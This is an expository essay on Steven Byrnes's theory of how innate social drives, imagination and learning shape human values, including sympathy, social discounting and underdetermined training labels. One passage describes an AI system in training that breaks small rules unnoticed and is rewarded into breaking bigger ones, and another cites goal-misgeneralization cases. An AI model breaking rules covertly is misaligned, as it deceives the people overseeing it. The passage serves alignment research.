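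The desire-first route is more interesting for abstract values because it leads from an ordinary like or dislike to a principle. Byrnes uses it to explain his own honesty. He hates being confused and loves to understand things, and he thinks this grew into pride in being truthful and clear with others. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, but publicly disagreeing with people who will think less of him for it hardly bothers him if he is confident he is right. He offers this as evidence that he isn't just afraid of disapproval. He explains compassion similarly. Everyone likes being around people who are kind to them, so they come to admire kindness and then take pride in their own.

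The accountant could have followed either route. She may have admired the colleague who told her about the charity. Or perhaps a teacher once punished her for something she hadn't done. She may then have come to admire people who stand up for the innocent, and now be proud to be one of them. In that case the pain of being punished provided the original label, and her admiration for other people extended its value to prisoners in another country.

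The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on instructed fear. Byrnes relies mainly on introspection and everyday examples, and nobody has identified the neurons that he thinks produce Approval Reward. The theory can also explain too much. If a teenager copies her friends, it can say she wants their approval, and if she defies them, it can say she wants approval from somebody else, such as a musician or a character in a novel. Byrnes accepts that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure whom people admire before those people take up a cause.

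### Do culture and reasoning come first?

In 2025 Byrnes and Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, discussed whether abstract morality comes mostly from innate social drives, as Byrnes holds, or from culture and explicit reasoning, whose results people later come to feel.

Under this learning rule, reasoning could produce feelings. Suppose a student spends an hour working out that a tax rule is unfair. If her brain uses that verdict as the label for the thought of the rule, the thought's score moves toward the verdict. After enough cases, she may feel that a new rule is unfair before she can say why. No innate signal has to fire, so this would work as well for justice as for anything else.

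We need to explain why the verdict "unfair" would count as bad for her. A historian can learn which clothes a medieval law forbade to each rank and apply the rules perfectly, yet feel nothing when reading that a merchant broke them. Byrnes made a similar argument to a reader who suggested that children absorb kindness from their surroundings without any reward. He answered that there is no culture in which people are kind because it has never occurred to them to be cruel, so they need some motive to choose kindness. He also pointed out that people are selective about what they absorb. Thirteen-year-olds eagerly copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore the tastes of forty-year-olds, although they live among both.

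Culture and reasoning explain what people value better than a drive for approval does. A society that admired ruthlessness could satisfy that drive as well as one that admired honesty, so the drive alone cannot explain why the accountant cares about fair trials in particular. Reasoning can also lead people to conclusions their friends dislike. The instruction experiments partly support the role of culture and reasoning, since words changed people's value signals without anyone's approval. They also support Byrnes's view, because the words had an effect only by referring to a shock.

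The two accounts could both be right if culture and argument supply the content of moral values while social drives make people care about it. They disagree more sharply about people who lack those drives. Byrnes thinks some sociopaths may have no Approval Reward, though they grow up with the same laws, stories and arguments as their neighbors. If culture and reasoning were enough, the sociopaths who reason well should feel ordinary outrage at a wrongful conviction. If they could explain why the conviction was wrong but did not mind it, that would support Byrnes's view, unless they also had weak bodily reactions to everything else.

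## Can imagining an outcome stand in for experiencing it?

An 18-year-old deciding whether to become a doctor or a music teacher has never lived either life, and she can't spend twenty years in each before choosing. She may have learned to admire both professions from her parents' approval, but she can't infer from her admiration how she would feel about either job on an ordinary day at forty. She can, however, imagine a day on a hospital ward and notice whether she likes the thought of it.

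### Building a scene and scoring it

Psychologists call this episodic simulation. *Episodic future thinking and episodic counterfactual thinking* (Schacter, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) describes it as using elements of past experience to picture events that might happen to a person or might have happened. The student has never worked in a hospital, but she has visited her grandmother in one and has stayed up all night before an exam. Her world model can combine the two memories into an imagined night shift.

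Her evaluators then score the scene as they would any other thought. If she imagines several scenes, she also has to combine their scores:

U = Σᵢ pᵢV(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a scene, V(xᵢ) is its score and pᵢ is the share of her working life she expects it to fill. Suppose being thanked by a recovered patient scores 0.8, a night shift −0.4 and an afternoon of paperwork −0.1. If she weights the scenes equally, U = (0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.1, so medicine looks mildly appealing.

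The score a student gives an imagined outcome depends heavily on which memories she uses. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* found that people in a reward task seemed to choose more by recalling individual past trials than by keeping a running average. When something reminded them of a particular trial, the reward they had received on it influenced their next choice. A student who remembers her grandmother's recovery may therefore score medicine higher than one who remembers a death.

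### Foods that nobody had tasted

In 2013, researchers at University College London studied how the brain evaluates something it has never encountered. They invented 13 foods, each combining two familiar ones, such as tea jelly, beetroot custard and an avocado-raspberry smoothie. Nineteen people saw the foods but could not taste or smell them, then imagined some of them while in a scanner.

The method relied on the fact that neurons activated twice in quick succession respond less strongly the second time. In the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, tea jelly produced a weaker response just after people had imagined tea than just after they had imagined avocado. This suggests that people reused their memory of tea to imagine tea jelly. In the prefrontal region, tea and jelly also each began to weaken the response to the other, presumably because people had been thinking of them together.

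Another 19 people, who had tasted each food once beforehand, showed less of this effect. It also faded in the first group as the session went on, even though they still hadn't tasted anything. The researchers concluded that repeated imagining had given tea jelly its own representation, and they suggested that imagining a food might train the brain's evaluators as eating it does. They did not measure such training directly.

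On average, people who had only imagined the foods valued them about as much as people who had tasted them. That is encouraging, but individuals may have made large errors in both directions that cancelled out in the average, and groups of 19 are too small to detect modest differences. It is also much harder to imagine a career by combining memories than to imagine a dessert with two ingredients that way.

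### Liking a place after an imagined meeting

Imagining something can also change what a person likes. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked 18 people to repeatedly imagine meeting people they knew and either liked or disliked, in familiar places they felt neutral about. Afterward, participants liked the places more than before, especially those where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. A preregistered replication with 30 people found the same difference.

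Value seems to have spread by association here, even though participants had paired the person and the place only in their imagination. During the imagined meetings, vmPFC activity was higher the more participants liked the person, and higher activity also predicted a larger increase in liking for the place. But participants also came to like places more after imagining meeting someone they disliked there, though the increase was smaller. Thinking about a place several times may be enough to make it more appealing.

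Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, tested whether the error-correcting rule could explain this kind of learning. In each of 96 trials, 49 people chose one of two acquaintances and spent eight seconds imagining a scenario with that person. In one scenario the acquaintance wished them a happy birthday, and in another returned their bicycle broken. Some acquaintances came with a pleasant scenario 80% of the time and others 30% of the time. Participants rated how pleasant each imagined scene was, and the researchers used the rating as the reward r:

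Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the acquaintance's value, which starts at 0.5. If r is 1 for a pleasant scene and α is 0.2, one pleasant scene raises Q to 0.6 and a second to 0.68. This rule fit people's choices better than alternatives such as a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The error r − Q also correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to errors in predicting real rewards. By the end, participants liked the first set of acquaintances more than before, while their liking for the second set hadn't changed.

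If predictors learned nothing from imagined events, as in the strict version of Byrnes's model, neither result should have occurred. But the second experiment only partly tests imagination, because the researchers wrote the scenarios. The broken bicycle surprised participants because a sentence on a screen introduced it. The student who daydreams about medicine makes up her own scenarios, and they will probably be pleasant if she already likes the idea. Dabas and colleagues raise a related worry about people with anxiety or depression, whose imagined disasters could keep confirming their fears because no real event corrects them.

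### Do vivid scenes make people more patient?

The student would also have to wait about fifteen years to become an established doctor. People generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. They often describe it with a hyperbola:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts. With k = 0.01 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.3, or about $77, so the person would rather have $80 today. If k falls to 0.005, the same $100 is worth about $87, so the person waits for it instead of taking the $80.

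The formula also predicts that people will change their minds. Suppose k is 0.01 again and both payments move a year further away. The $80 is now worth about $17 and the $100 about $20, so the person plans to wait for the larger payment but takes the smaller one when the time comes. Many students will recognize this pattern from their plans to start revising next month. At the same k, a reward fifteen years away would keep less than 2% of its value, so hardly anyone would train as a doctor for the eventual rewards.

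Imagining the future might help by making it seem less remote. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* describes an experiment in which people imagined enjoyable events happening either now or in the future. The vmPFC was less active for future events. A week later, the people with the smallest drop were the most patient when they chose between sums of money.

In *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting* (2010), Jan Peters and Christian Büchel had people choose between sooner and later payments while reminding them of events they had planned for around the time the later payment would arrive. The reminders made people more patient, especially those who spontaneously pictured the events.

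*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit) combined 174 results from 48 articles on choices about money or health. Imagining future events made choices more farsighted by g = 0.44, where g is nearly the same measure as the d in the disgust studies. One correction for missing studies lowered this to 0.30. Unpublished experiments averaged 0.31, which was not reliably different from zero. *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of people with higher weight, also found a benefit.

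The effect was larger when the imagined scenes were vivid, and larger when they were pleasant (g = 0.52) than when they were neutral (g = 0.18). The few studies of unpleasant scenes found no reliable effect. We would expect this pattern if people add the score of the imagined scene to the value of waiting. The effect was largest in the studies where it was hardest for participants to guess what the experimenters wanted, which suggests that such guessing doesn't explain it.

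It is less clear that people were judging the delayed reward itself. Imagining how they would spend the money, or what better health would bring, had a larger effect (g = 0.71), but imagining some other future event also had an effect (g = 0.39), even though a holiday next June, for example, doesn't make $100 next June more useful. According to *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting*, most such interventions do not ask people to imagine receiving the reward, and they may work by directing attention to the future more broadly.

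The imagined scene may not even need to be in the future, since *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* reports a similar effect when people imagined a different present. Memories seem to work less well. Across three experiments in *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), recalling past events before choosing did not reliably make people more patient. So a vivid scene can make people more willing to wait, but this is weak evidence that they have worked out what the outcome would be like.

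### People who cannot picture their own future

If people had to imagine distant rewards to value them, those who had lost the ability to imagine them should care only about the present. A motorcycle accident left a man known as K.C. unable to recall any event from his life in detail. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as blank, like being in an empty room and being told to find a chair.

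In *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) tested K.C. and five other men with amnesia. Most of them were clearly worse than healthy people at describing imagined future events. The men then chose between hypothetical payments now and larger ones a week to ten years later. For each delay, a computer program adjusted the choices until it found the immediate payment that each man valued as much as the later one. All six discounted the later payments at a normal rate, with scores between about the 25th and 81st percentiles of healthy volunteers.

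One of them said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, as he had learned to do in his former profession. Four others, including K.C., said they had relied on a "gut feeling." K.C. could not imagine spending the money and supposed he would put it in the bank.

A learned evaluator could produce such a feeling from the words "$2,000 in three years" without an imagined scene, because "$2,000" has a positive weight and "three years" makes the offer less attractive. Patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, do discount delayed rewards unusually steeply. For choices about money, an intact evaluator may therefore matter more than the ability to build scenes.

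But money is an easy case, because the six men had decades of experience with it before they lost their memories, and both the amount and the delay were on the screen. A career comes with no such figures. The student could still have a gut feeling about medicine, because years of hearing people praise doctors would give the word "doctor" a score, but that score would reflect what others think of the profession and might have little to do with how much she would like the work.

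Researchers disagree about whether people with amnesia can benefit from thinking about the future. Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, reminded patients of specific plans of their own, such as a granddaughter's birthday party. Most became more willing to wait for a larger reward, as healthy people do. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, reported no such change in their own patients, but they had asked them to imagine hypothetical events, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month's time. Someone can know that a granddaughter's birthday is coming and that it will be pleasant without being able to picture the party.

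If that explanation is right, general knowledge can partly substitute for imagining a scene. Palombo and colleagues point out that the explanation still needs testing, since Kwan's group did not ask patients what the reminders had brought to mind. They also note that rats with hippocampal damage do become more impatient. Unlike people, who can read the offer, rats have to learn about rewards and delays by experiencing them.

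Another patient shows that picturing a scene and picturing one's own future are partly separate abilities. *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2017) describes SG, a man who, after a cardiac arrest, lost the memories of his entire life. He could imagine fictitious events that did not involve him, but not events in his own future. Similarly, the student might picture a doctor's day in detail without learning much about how she herself would feel during it.

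### Wrong predictions about feelings

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people usually expect events to affect their feelings more strongly, and for longer, than those events actually do. For a 1998 paper, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, which gives an academic a permanent job. The professors expected to be considerably happier for about five years if they got tenure than if they were turned down. But among former assistant professors whose decisions had come within the past five years, those who had received tenure were not reliably happier than those who had not.

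The predictions and the reports came from different people, so the comparison doesn't show how far off any one person's prediction was. The question also focused the predictors on tenure, while the others were reporting on their lives as a whole. Wilson and Gilbert give this difference in attention as one of the explanations for such errors. Someone who imagines getting tenure pictures the phone call and forgets the commute and the children, which will be much the same either way.

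The student's sum can go wrong like this even if each of her scores is accurate. She gave equal weight to the grateful patient, the night shift and the paperwork. Suppose that these actually fill 5%, 25% and 70% of a doctor's time. Then

U = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.70 × (−0.1) = −0.13

and medicine goes from mildly appealing to mildly unpleasant. Knowing more about how doctors spend their days would correct this error. It would not correct an error in the scores themselves, which come from the evaluators of an 18-year-old. By forty she may have got used to night shifts, or come to enjoy a kind of problem she hasn't yet heard of.

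Mistakes of this kind also complicate the experiments on patience. Rösch and colleagues note that because people tend to overestimate how good a reward will feel and for how long, imagining it may sometimes lead them to overvalue the future. Other research they cite found that merely fantasizing about a happy outcome can make people less likely to work toward it.

### When imagining adds information

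Even without these biases, there is a limit to what a person can learn by imagining. Suppose that an evaluator is a weighted sum, and that an imagined scene x is a blend of two remembered experiences, x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Then

V(x) = a₁V(x₁) + a₂V(x₂)

If tea scores 0.6 and jelly scores 0.4, an imagined equal blend scores 0.5, however well or badly the two go together, because its score comes only from the labels that tea and jelly received in the past. As with the corrupt judge, using the evaluator's own score as the label would not change the evaluator.

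Imagining can still teach the student something if it brings in knowledge that her evaluator had not been using. Suppose the bare thought of being a doctor scores 0.6 because she has often heard people praise doctors. She has known for years that hospitals are open at night, but she doesn't think of night shifts when she hears the word "doctor". If she then imagines a typical week in detail and arrives at a score of −0.13, that result can act as a label for the original thought. With α = 0.5, the thought's score falls from 0.6 to about 0.24. Her estimate is now better, even though she has received no new evidence from outside.

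She can also learn something if the imagined scene sets off an innate reaction. If picturing an operation makes her feel sick, the nausea is a real event in her body, and it could label the thought of surgery as unpleasant. In Byrnes's model, though, innate circuits respond to an imagined operation only through a predictor that has already learned to associate blood with nausea. The reaction then trains a second evaluator on what that predictor had learned, and if the predictor was wrong about how she would feel in an operating room, the second evaluator will be wrong too.

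The accountant could have come to care about prisoners in this way. When she pictures a locked cell, her existing fear of confinement may make her uneasy, and she can come to associate that unease with the thought of a wrongful conviction. But how uneasy she feels depends on what she would mind about the cell, and a prisoner might suffer most from something she would never think to picture.

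## How does concern reach people one has never met?

When the accountant pictures a locked cell, her unease could come from dreading prison for herself, without any concern for the people in it. To care about a prisoner, she has to react to feelings she attributes to him, although she has never seen or heard him. Byrnes has proposed a circuit that would make this possible, and other researchers have measured how far people's generosity extends.

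### Detecting a person who is not there

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that people have crude innate detectors for faces, voices, the human gait and certain kinds of touch. Any of these can switch on what Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals behave differently toward their own species, as in mating and parenting. He doesn't know which neurons make up the flag, but he guesses that they are in the hypothalamus. He suggests finding them by locating the innate face detector and following its outputs.

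The flag serves as the label for a learned predictor. As a child interacts with parents and playmates, the predictor learns to associate the flag with whatever is active in her world model at the time, including her concept of a person. It learns only while somebody is present, much as the spider predictor learns only while a spider is in view. When she is alone, it keeps scoring her thoughts and can switch on the flag by itself. A sentence about a prisoner she has never met could then trigger the flag, even though it originally required a face.

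The flag shows only that she is thinking about a person. To explain how her brain registers the prisoner's feelings, Byrnes adds a brief shift of attention. For a fraction of a second, the flag disconnects her concepts of feelings from the state of her own body, so the active concepts are those she associates with the prisoner, such as fear. A second predictor, trained on her own feelings, responds to these concepts as usual. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the predictor's output as information about him.

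Two more signals determine how much his feelings matter to her. One represents whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy, and the other is her arousal, which reflects how important he seems. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple version would be

R = c × f × a × p

Here R is the reward, c is the strength of the flag and a is her arousal, with c and a both between 0 and 1. The friend-or-enemy signal f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and p runs from −1 if the other person seems miserable to 1 if he seems delighted. With c = 0.8, f = 0.5, a = 0.5 and p = −0.9, R is −0.18, so Sympathy Reward makes thinking about the prisoner mildly unpleasant. If she saw him as an enemy, f would be negative and his misery would please her.

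Such a circuit could keep her concern from fading. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a lasting value needs a reward that also extends to new cases. If closing your eyes stopped a spider from being unpleasant, you would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. The disgust score for the corrupt judge fell by 8% with each thought when the label was 0. But R is a real reward, so each thought about the prisoner gives her valence predictor a label of −0.18, and its score settles there.

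The circuit can respond only to what other people seem to feel, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a trial or a confession. Byrnes accepts that Sympathy Reward alone would push people toward slipping antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. It would also make drugging the prisoner so that he was content in his cell about as appealing as releasing him. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually overrides such impulses. Sympathy Reward could therefore explain why the prisoner's misery troubles the accountant, but not why it matters to her that he is innocent.

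### A button that harms aliens

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes uses a thought experiment to examine concern for beings nobody will ever meet. An all-powerful being named Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, an intelligent alien will get an annoying speck of dust in its eye, but 100,000 people will never catch HIV. The alien is so far away that no signal from it can reach him. He presses the button. Omega returns each day with a worse offer, and on the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

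He compares this with an AI system in training that breaks small rules without getting caught. Each success brings a reward, so the system learns to break bigger ones. Byrnes doesn't learn to accept worse deals in the same way, because the later ones would leave him knowing what he had done to the aliens, and he expects that thought to be as unpleasant as a stubbed toe. The aliens might have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so his innate detectors might not respond even if he met them. He originally attributed much of this concern to paused learning, meaning that people learn compassion when others are present and don't unlearn it when others are absent.

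In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes wrote that he had overstated this connection. Paused learning alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, not kindness. His refusal depends on a reward that responds to his belief about how the aliens are doing.

Pausing learning can only preserve a reaction that an agent already has. Suppose an agent gets reward only from tea and other things that reach it, and its learning has stopped. It keeps its existing attitude toward aliens, and if that was indifference, it presses the button. A second agent gets negative reward whenever it believes that others are suffering. It will tend to refuse even if it never stops learning, because learning only confirms that harming others is unpleasant. Pausing is still useful in Byrnes's model, because otherwise the predictor behind the flag might learn from long hours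 alone that thoughts of absent people don't count.

The example relies on Byrnes's intuition about a choice that nobody will face. He might also refuse because he would be ashamed of himself, which would be Approval Reward. Culture and reasoning may have shaped his intuition too. One reader pointed out that very few people before the 18th century had moral intuitions like those of utilitarians. How people treat real strangers is a better test.

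### How generosity falls with social distance

Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how much money people would give up so that someone else could have $75. In experiments of this kind, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely recognize at number 100. They might then choose between $45 for themselves and $75 for person 10. The experimenters vary the first amount to find the point at which people switch. That amount falls with the other person's place on the list in the same way as the value of a delayed reward falls with time:

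v = V/(1 + kN)

N is the person's place on the list, V is the undiscounted value and k measures how steeply generosity falls. Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, fitted this curve to the median choices of 40 students in Texas and got V = $67.19 and k = 0.055. On this curve, the students would give up about $64 for the closest person, $43 for the tenth, $18 for the fiftieth and $10 for the hundredth. Generosity drops quickly among friends and then begins to level off. An exponential curve, which falls by the same percentage with each step, fit less well and predicted only $5 for the hundredth person.

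The students were more generous about losses. By the same kind of curve, they would pay about $16 to spare the hundredth person a $75 loss. This could mean a stranger's misfortune affects people more than a stranger's good luck, but an earlier study of German participants and one of two Japanese studies found no such difference.

These choices were hypothetical, so generosity cost the participants nothing. In *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) therefore had 20 students bring the names and addresses of people on their lists, selected one choice at random, and mailed a money order to the person it favored. The students' k was 0.065, compared with 0.052 for 20 students who made the same choices with imaginary money. The difference was not statistically reliable, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this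 small. The lists also stopped at person 20, so the study did not measure generosity toward strangers.

Even person 100 is someone the students might recognize, unlike a prisoner in another country. If we ranked the prisoner one millionth on the list, the Texas curve would value $75 for him at about a tenth of a cent. But people send money to famine victims they have never met, so the curve probably can't be extended that far.

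Byrnes's circuit would lead us to expect some decline, because acquaintances seem less important than friends and arouse less warmth. But it doesn't predict this particular curve, and generosity could also decline for other reasons, such as friends being more likely to return the favor. When giving to charity, people may also doubt that their help will work at a distance. *Too Far to Help* (Toure-Tillery and Fishbach, 2017) found that people donated more when recipients were closer or seemed closer, partly because they expected a nearby gift to have more impact. This doubt matters less in the list experiments, where the other person receives $75 whoever they are.

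Strombach and colleagues (2015) scanned people as they chose between a large reward for themselves and smaller rewards for both themselves and someone at a given social distance. Generous choices engaged the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area toward the back of the brain that helps people work out what others are thinking. TPJ activity rose with the conflict between selfish and generous motives. The researchers concluded from how it varied with vmPFC activity that the TPJ adds other people's interests to a value signal that would otherwise cover only one's own rewards.

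The same research group found evidence that this area affects choices. Sellitto (2021) reports that disrupting it with magnetic pulses made social discounting steeper, meaning that people became less willing to support strangers.

Both results suggest that concern for distant people takes some mental work. This fits Byrnes's theory, because the learned parts of the brain have to represent another person's situation before the flag and the feelings can be read from it. It also fits a theory in which people reason their way to generosity without any innate sympathy. The experiments didn't look for the crucial signal in Byrnes's theory, which would come from a small cluster of cells deep in the brain.

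### People who give a kidney to a stranger

About one American in a million donates a kidney to a stranger each year. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, gave the list task to 217 people who had done something unusually altruistic and to 58 who had not. People who had donated a kidney to a stranger had a k about a quarter as large as the comparison group's (ln k was 1.33 lower, and e^−1.33 ≈ 0.26). With that k, the amount given to the hundredth person on the Texas curve would be about $27 instead of $10. The true ratio between the two groups' k values could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to two-thirds.

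Aid workers and people who had donated a kidney to someone they chose also discounted less steeply than the comparison group. The differences for heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors were in the same direction but were not statistically reliable. All these people took the test after their altruistic act, so some may have become more generous because of it or answered to fit how they now saw themselves.

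*Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* suggests that impartial altruists' concern for strangers doesn't come at the expense of people close to them. This counts against the idea that everyone has a fixed amount of concern to distribute.

Ordinary approval doesn't explain the behavior of altruistic organ donors well either. Kalenscher (2017) points out that other people do not always admire these donors and occasionally disapprove of the donation. Byrnes could still reply that the donors want the approval of someone they imagine.

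It is also unclear whether training can produce this kind of generosity. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, found that brain activity in extraordinary altruists tracked the value of other people's welfare as the discounting formula predicts. They also tested training in loving-kindness meditation, which involves practicing wishing others well. The training made people's choices harder but no more generous. We would expect generosity to stay the same if thoughts of absent people don't train the predictors behind sympathy, though the training may also have been too short.

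### One victim or many

The formula for R has no term for the number of people. If the thought of one suffering prisoner gives −0.18, the thought of a thousand might give much the same, because the accountant can't picture a thousand faces. Sympathy should therefore be insensitive to how many people are suffering, unless people correct it by reasoning.

In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Those told that 2,000 birds were at risk offered an average of $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. They seem to have been reacting to a mental picture of one oil-soaked bird. But they also read that even the largest number was only about 2% of the bird population, so some may have thought that all three losses were small.

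People can take numbers into account when a task draws attention to them, as they did in Shenhav and Greene's hypothetical rescues, where the number of lives at risk varied between choices. Someone who sees only one number may be unable to tell whether it is large.

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) tested whether people give more to one identified victim than to a large group described by statistics. They paid people $5 for filling in surveys and then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. When the appeal combined Rokia's story with the statistics, the average was $1.43.

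The effect of Rokia's story on donations may not be real, although it seems to fit Byrnes's theory, since a child's face should switch on the flag more strongly than a statistic. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found a tiny average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, so the effect might still appear with real money, but the original result is now poor evidence about how people respond to faces.

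The failed replication doesn't show that people are sensitive to the number of victims. If they offer as much for one girl as for millions of people, they are ignoring that number, even if they have no special preference for Rokia.

### Flies, statues and enemies

Nearly everyone's innate detectors respond to family members, and nobody's respond to bacteria. For cases in between, Byrnes expects the learned predictor to differ from person to person. Some people care about the feelings of flies, while others see an insect as a little machine. A fly has no human face or voice, so whether it switches on the flag depends on which other traits the observer has come to associate with people, such as purposeful movement or struggling to escape.

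These associations can change. Byrnes describes people who regard bees as automatons until they read a blog post or their friends start to care about bees. A new belief can change the predictor's input without any training on bees. If someone learns that bees may feel pain, the sight of one caught in a web activates concepts that only people and pets used to activate.

More speculatively, Byrnes suggests that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until roughly 1300 to 800 BC. Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues of gods and took them to visit other statues, though people can also do such things out of duty, without feeling that a statue is alive. If he is right, the same innate detectors led to different boundaries between what seems alive and what doesn't in different cultures.

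Byrnes calls it a false negative when people are indifferent to the suffering of slaves and a false positive when they worry about the welfare of teddy bears. He considers Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA another false positive. These labels assume that we already know who can suffer. Byrnes takes no position on insects, and facts about the flag could not settle whether a bee feels anything.

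People can recognize an outsider as human and still feel no sympathy. If the friend-or-enemy signal is negative, the circuit works normally but turns the other person's pain into pleasure. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints only when they felt friendly toward them. He adds that the rats' behavior may not require anything like his circuit, since rats might just find the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding.

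People can also fail to register someone as a person. Someone who stares at a stranger's deformity may pay too little attention to the stranger's face for the flag to switch on. This lowers c in the formula, whereas hostility reverses f.

### Looking away

If another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people can get relief by helping or by no longer noticing, which is usually easier. Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward therefore gives people a motive to shut off their sympathy, and they can do so by changing any term in the formula. The accountant could turn the page, which brings c to zero. She could decide that the prisoner is unimportant, which lowers a, or that he was probably a criminal, which could make f negative. Or she could tell herself that prisons there are comfortable, which raises p.

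Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) tested whether people feel less compassion when it might cost them money. They showed people either one child refugee or eight. People who expected to be asked for a donation reported less compassion for the eight than for the one, but people who expected no request did not. This suggests that people were limiting their compassion to avoid the expense, and not just failing to picture eight children. The experiment needs a replication as large as Maier's before anyone relies on it.

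The same motive may explain a surprising result about altruists. Rhoads and colleagues found that heroic rescuers, aid workers and both groups of kidney donors scored lower than other people on a measure of personal distress, the tendency to become upset on one's own account in an emergency. People who aren't overwhelmed have less reason to look away. A very strong Sympathy Reward might therefore make someone less helpful, unless something else keeps their attention on the victim.

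Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever do pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks anxiety can hold their attention against their will, and that love and a general wish for company also play a part. He also thinks Approval Reward plays a large role, because people take pride in being compassionate.

The desire for approval probably does less to motivate concern for distant strangers. People judge whether someone is caring by watching how they behave around a person in trouble, so they learn nothing about someone who is abroad or hasn't heard about the problem. Byrnes uses this to explain why helping a little often draws more blame than doing nothing. A passerby who chats cheerfully with a homeless man and then leaves looks callous, while someone who never went near him goes unnoticed. Similarly, nobody would have blamed the accountant for ignoring prisoners she had never heard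 of, but her friends might judge her more harshly for taking the charity job and leaving after a year.

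## When the training labels fit several concepts, which one does the evaluator follow?

When the nine-year-old who would become an accountant said it was unfair to punish the whole class for what one boy did, her father's smile could have rewarded several things. She had objected to punishing innocent people, stuck up for her friends, and criticized a teacher. If those three always go together when he smiles, her evaluator can predict his smiles perfectly by valuing any of them. Years later, when she hears about innocent prisoners who are not her friends, the three no longer occur together.

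Underdetermination occurs when several concepts fit all the training labels equally well but disagree on new cases. Because the labels don't favor any of these concepts, which one the evaluator follows depends on the learner.

### Two features that always appear together

Suppose every training situation contains an intended feature, which we want the evaluator to value, and a superficial one that happens to come with it. The world model represents the intended feature at strength 1 and the superficial one at strength 2, perhaps because it is easier to notice. The label is always 1, so any weights that satisfy

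1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ = 1

fit perfectly. We would like w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But under the learning rule from the sour-milk example, each correction is proportional to a feature's strength. If both weights start at zero, w₂ stays twice as large as w₁, and learning stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. These are also the smallest weights that fit, meaning that w₁² + w₂² is as low as possible.

When each feature appears alone, the intended one now scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the superficial one scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The superficial feature is twice as strong but scores four times as high because its strength counts during both learning and scoring.

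Earlier experience can change this. If the evaluator starts with some weight on the intended feature (w₁ = 0.5), learning stops at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.2, which gives scores of 0.6 for the intended feature alone and 0.4 for the superficial one. Counterexamples have a larger effect, because if some training situations contain only the superficial feature and are labeled 0, the only weights that fit are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

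Machine learning researchers have known about this problem for years. In Lauro Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, published in 2022, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions another well-known case, in which a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

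### Fear that spreads through a category

When several concepts fit the labels, people often follow a category they already know. Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues (2012) showed volunteers pictures of animals and tools, and shocked the volunteers during pictures from only one category. Although no picture appeared twice, the volunteers came to expect a shock, and to sweat more, when they saw a new picture from that category.

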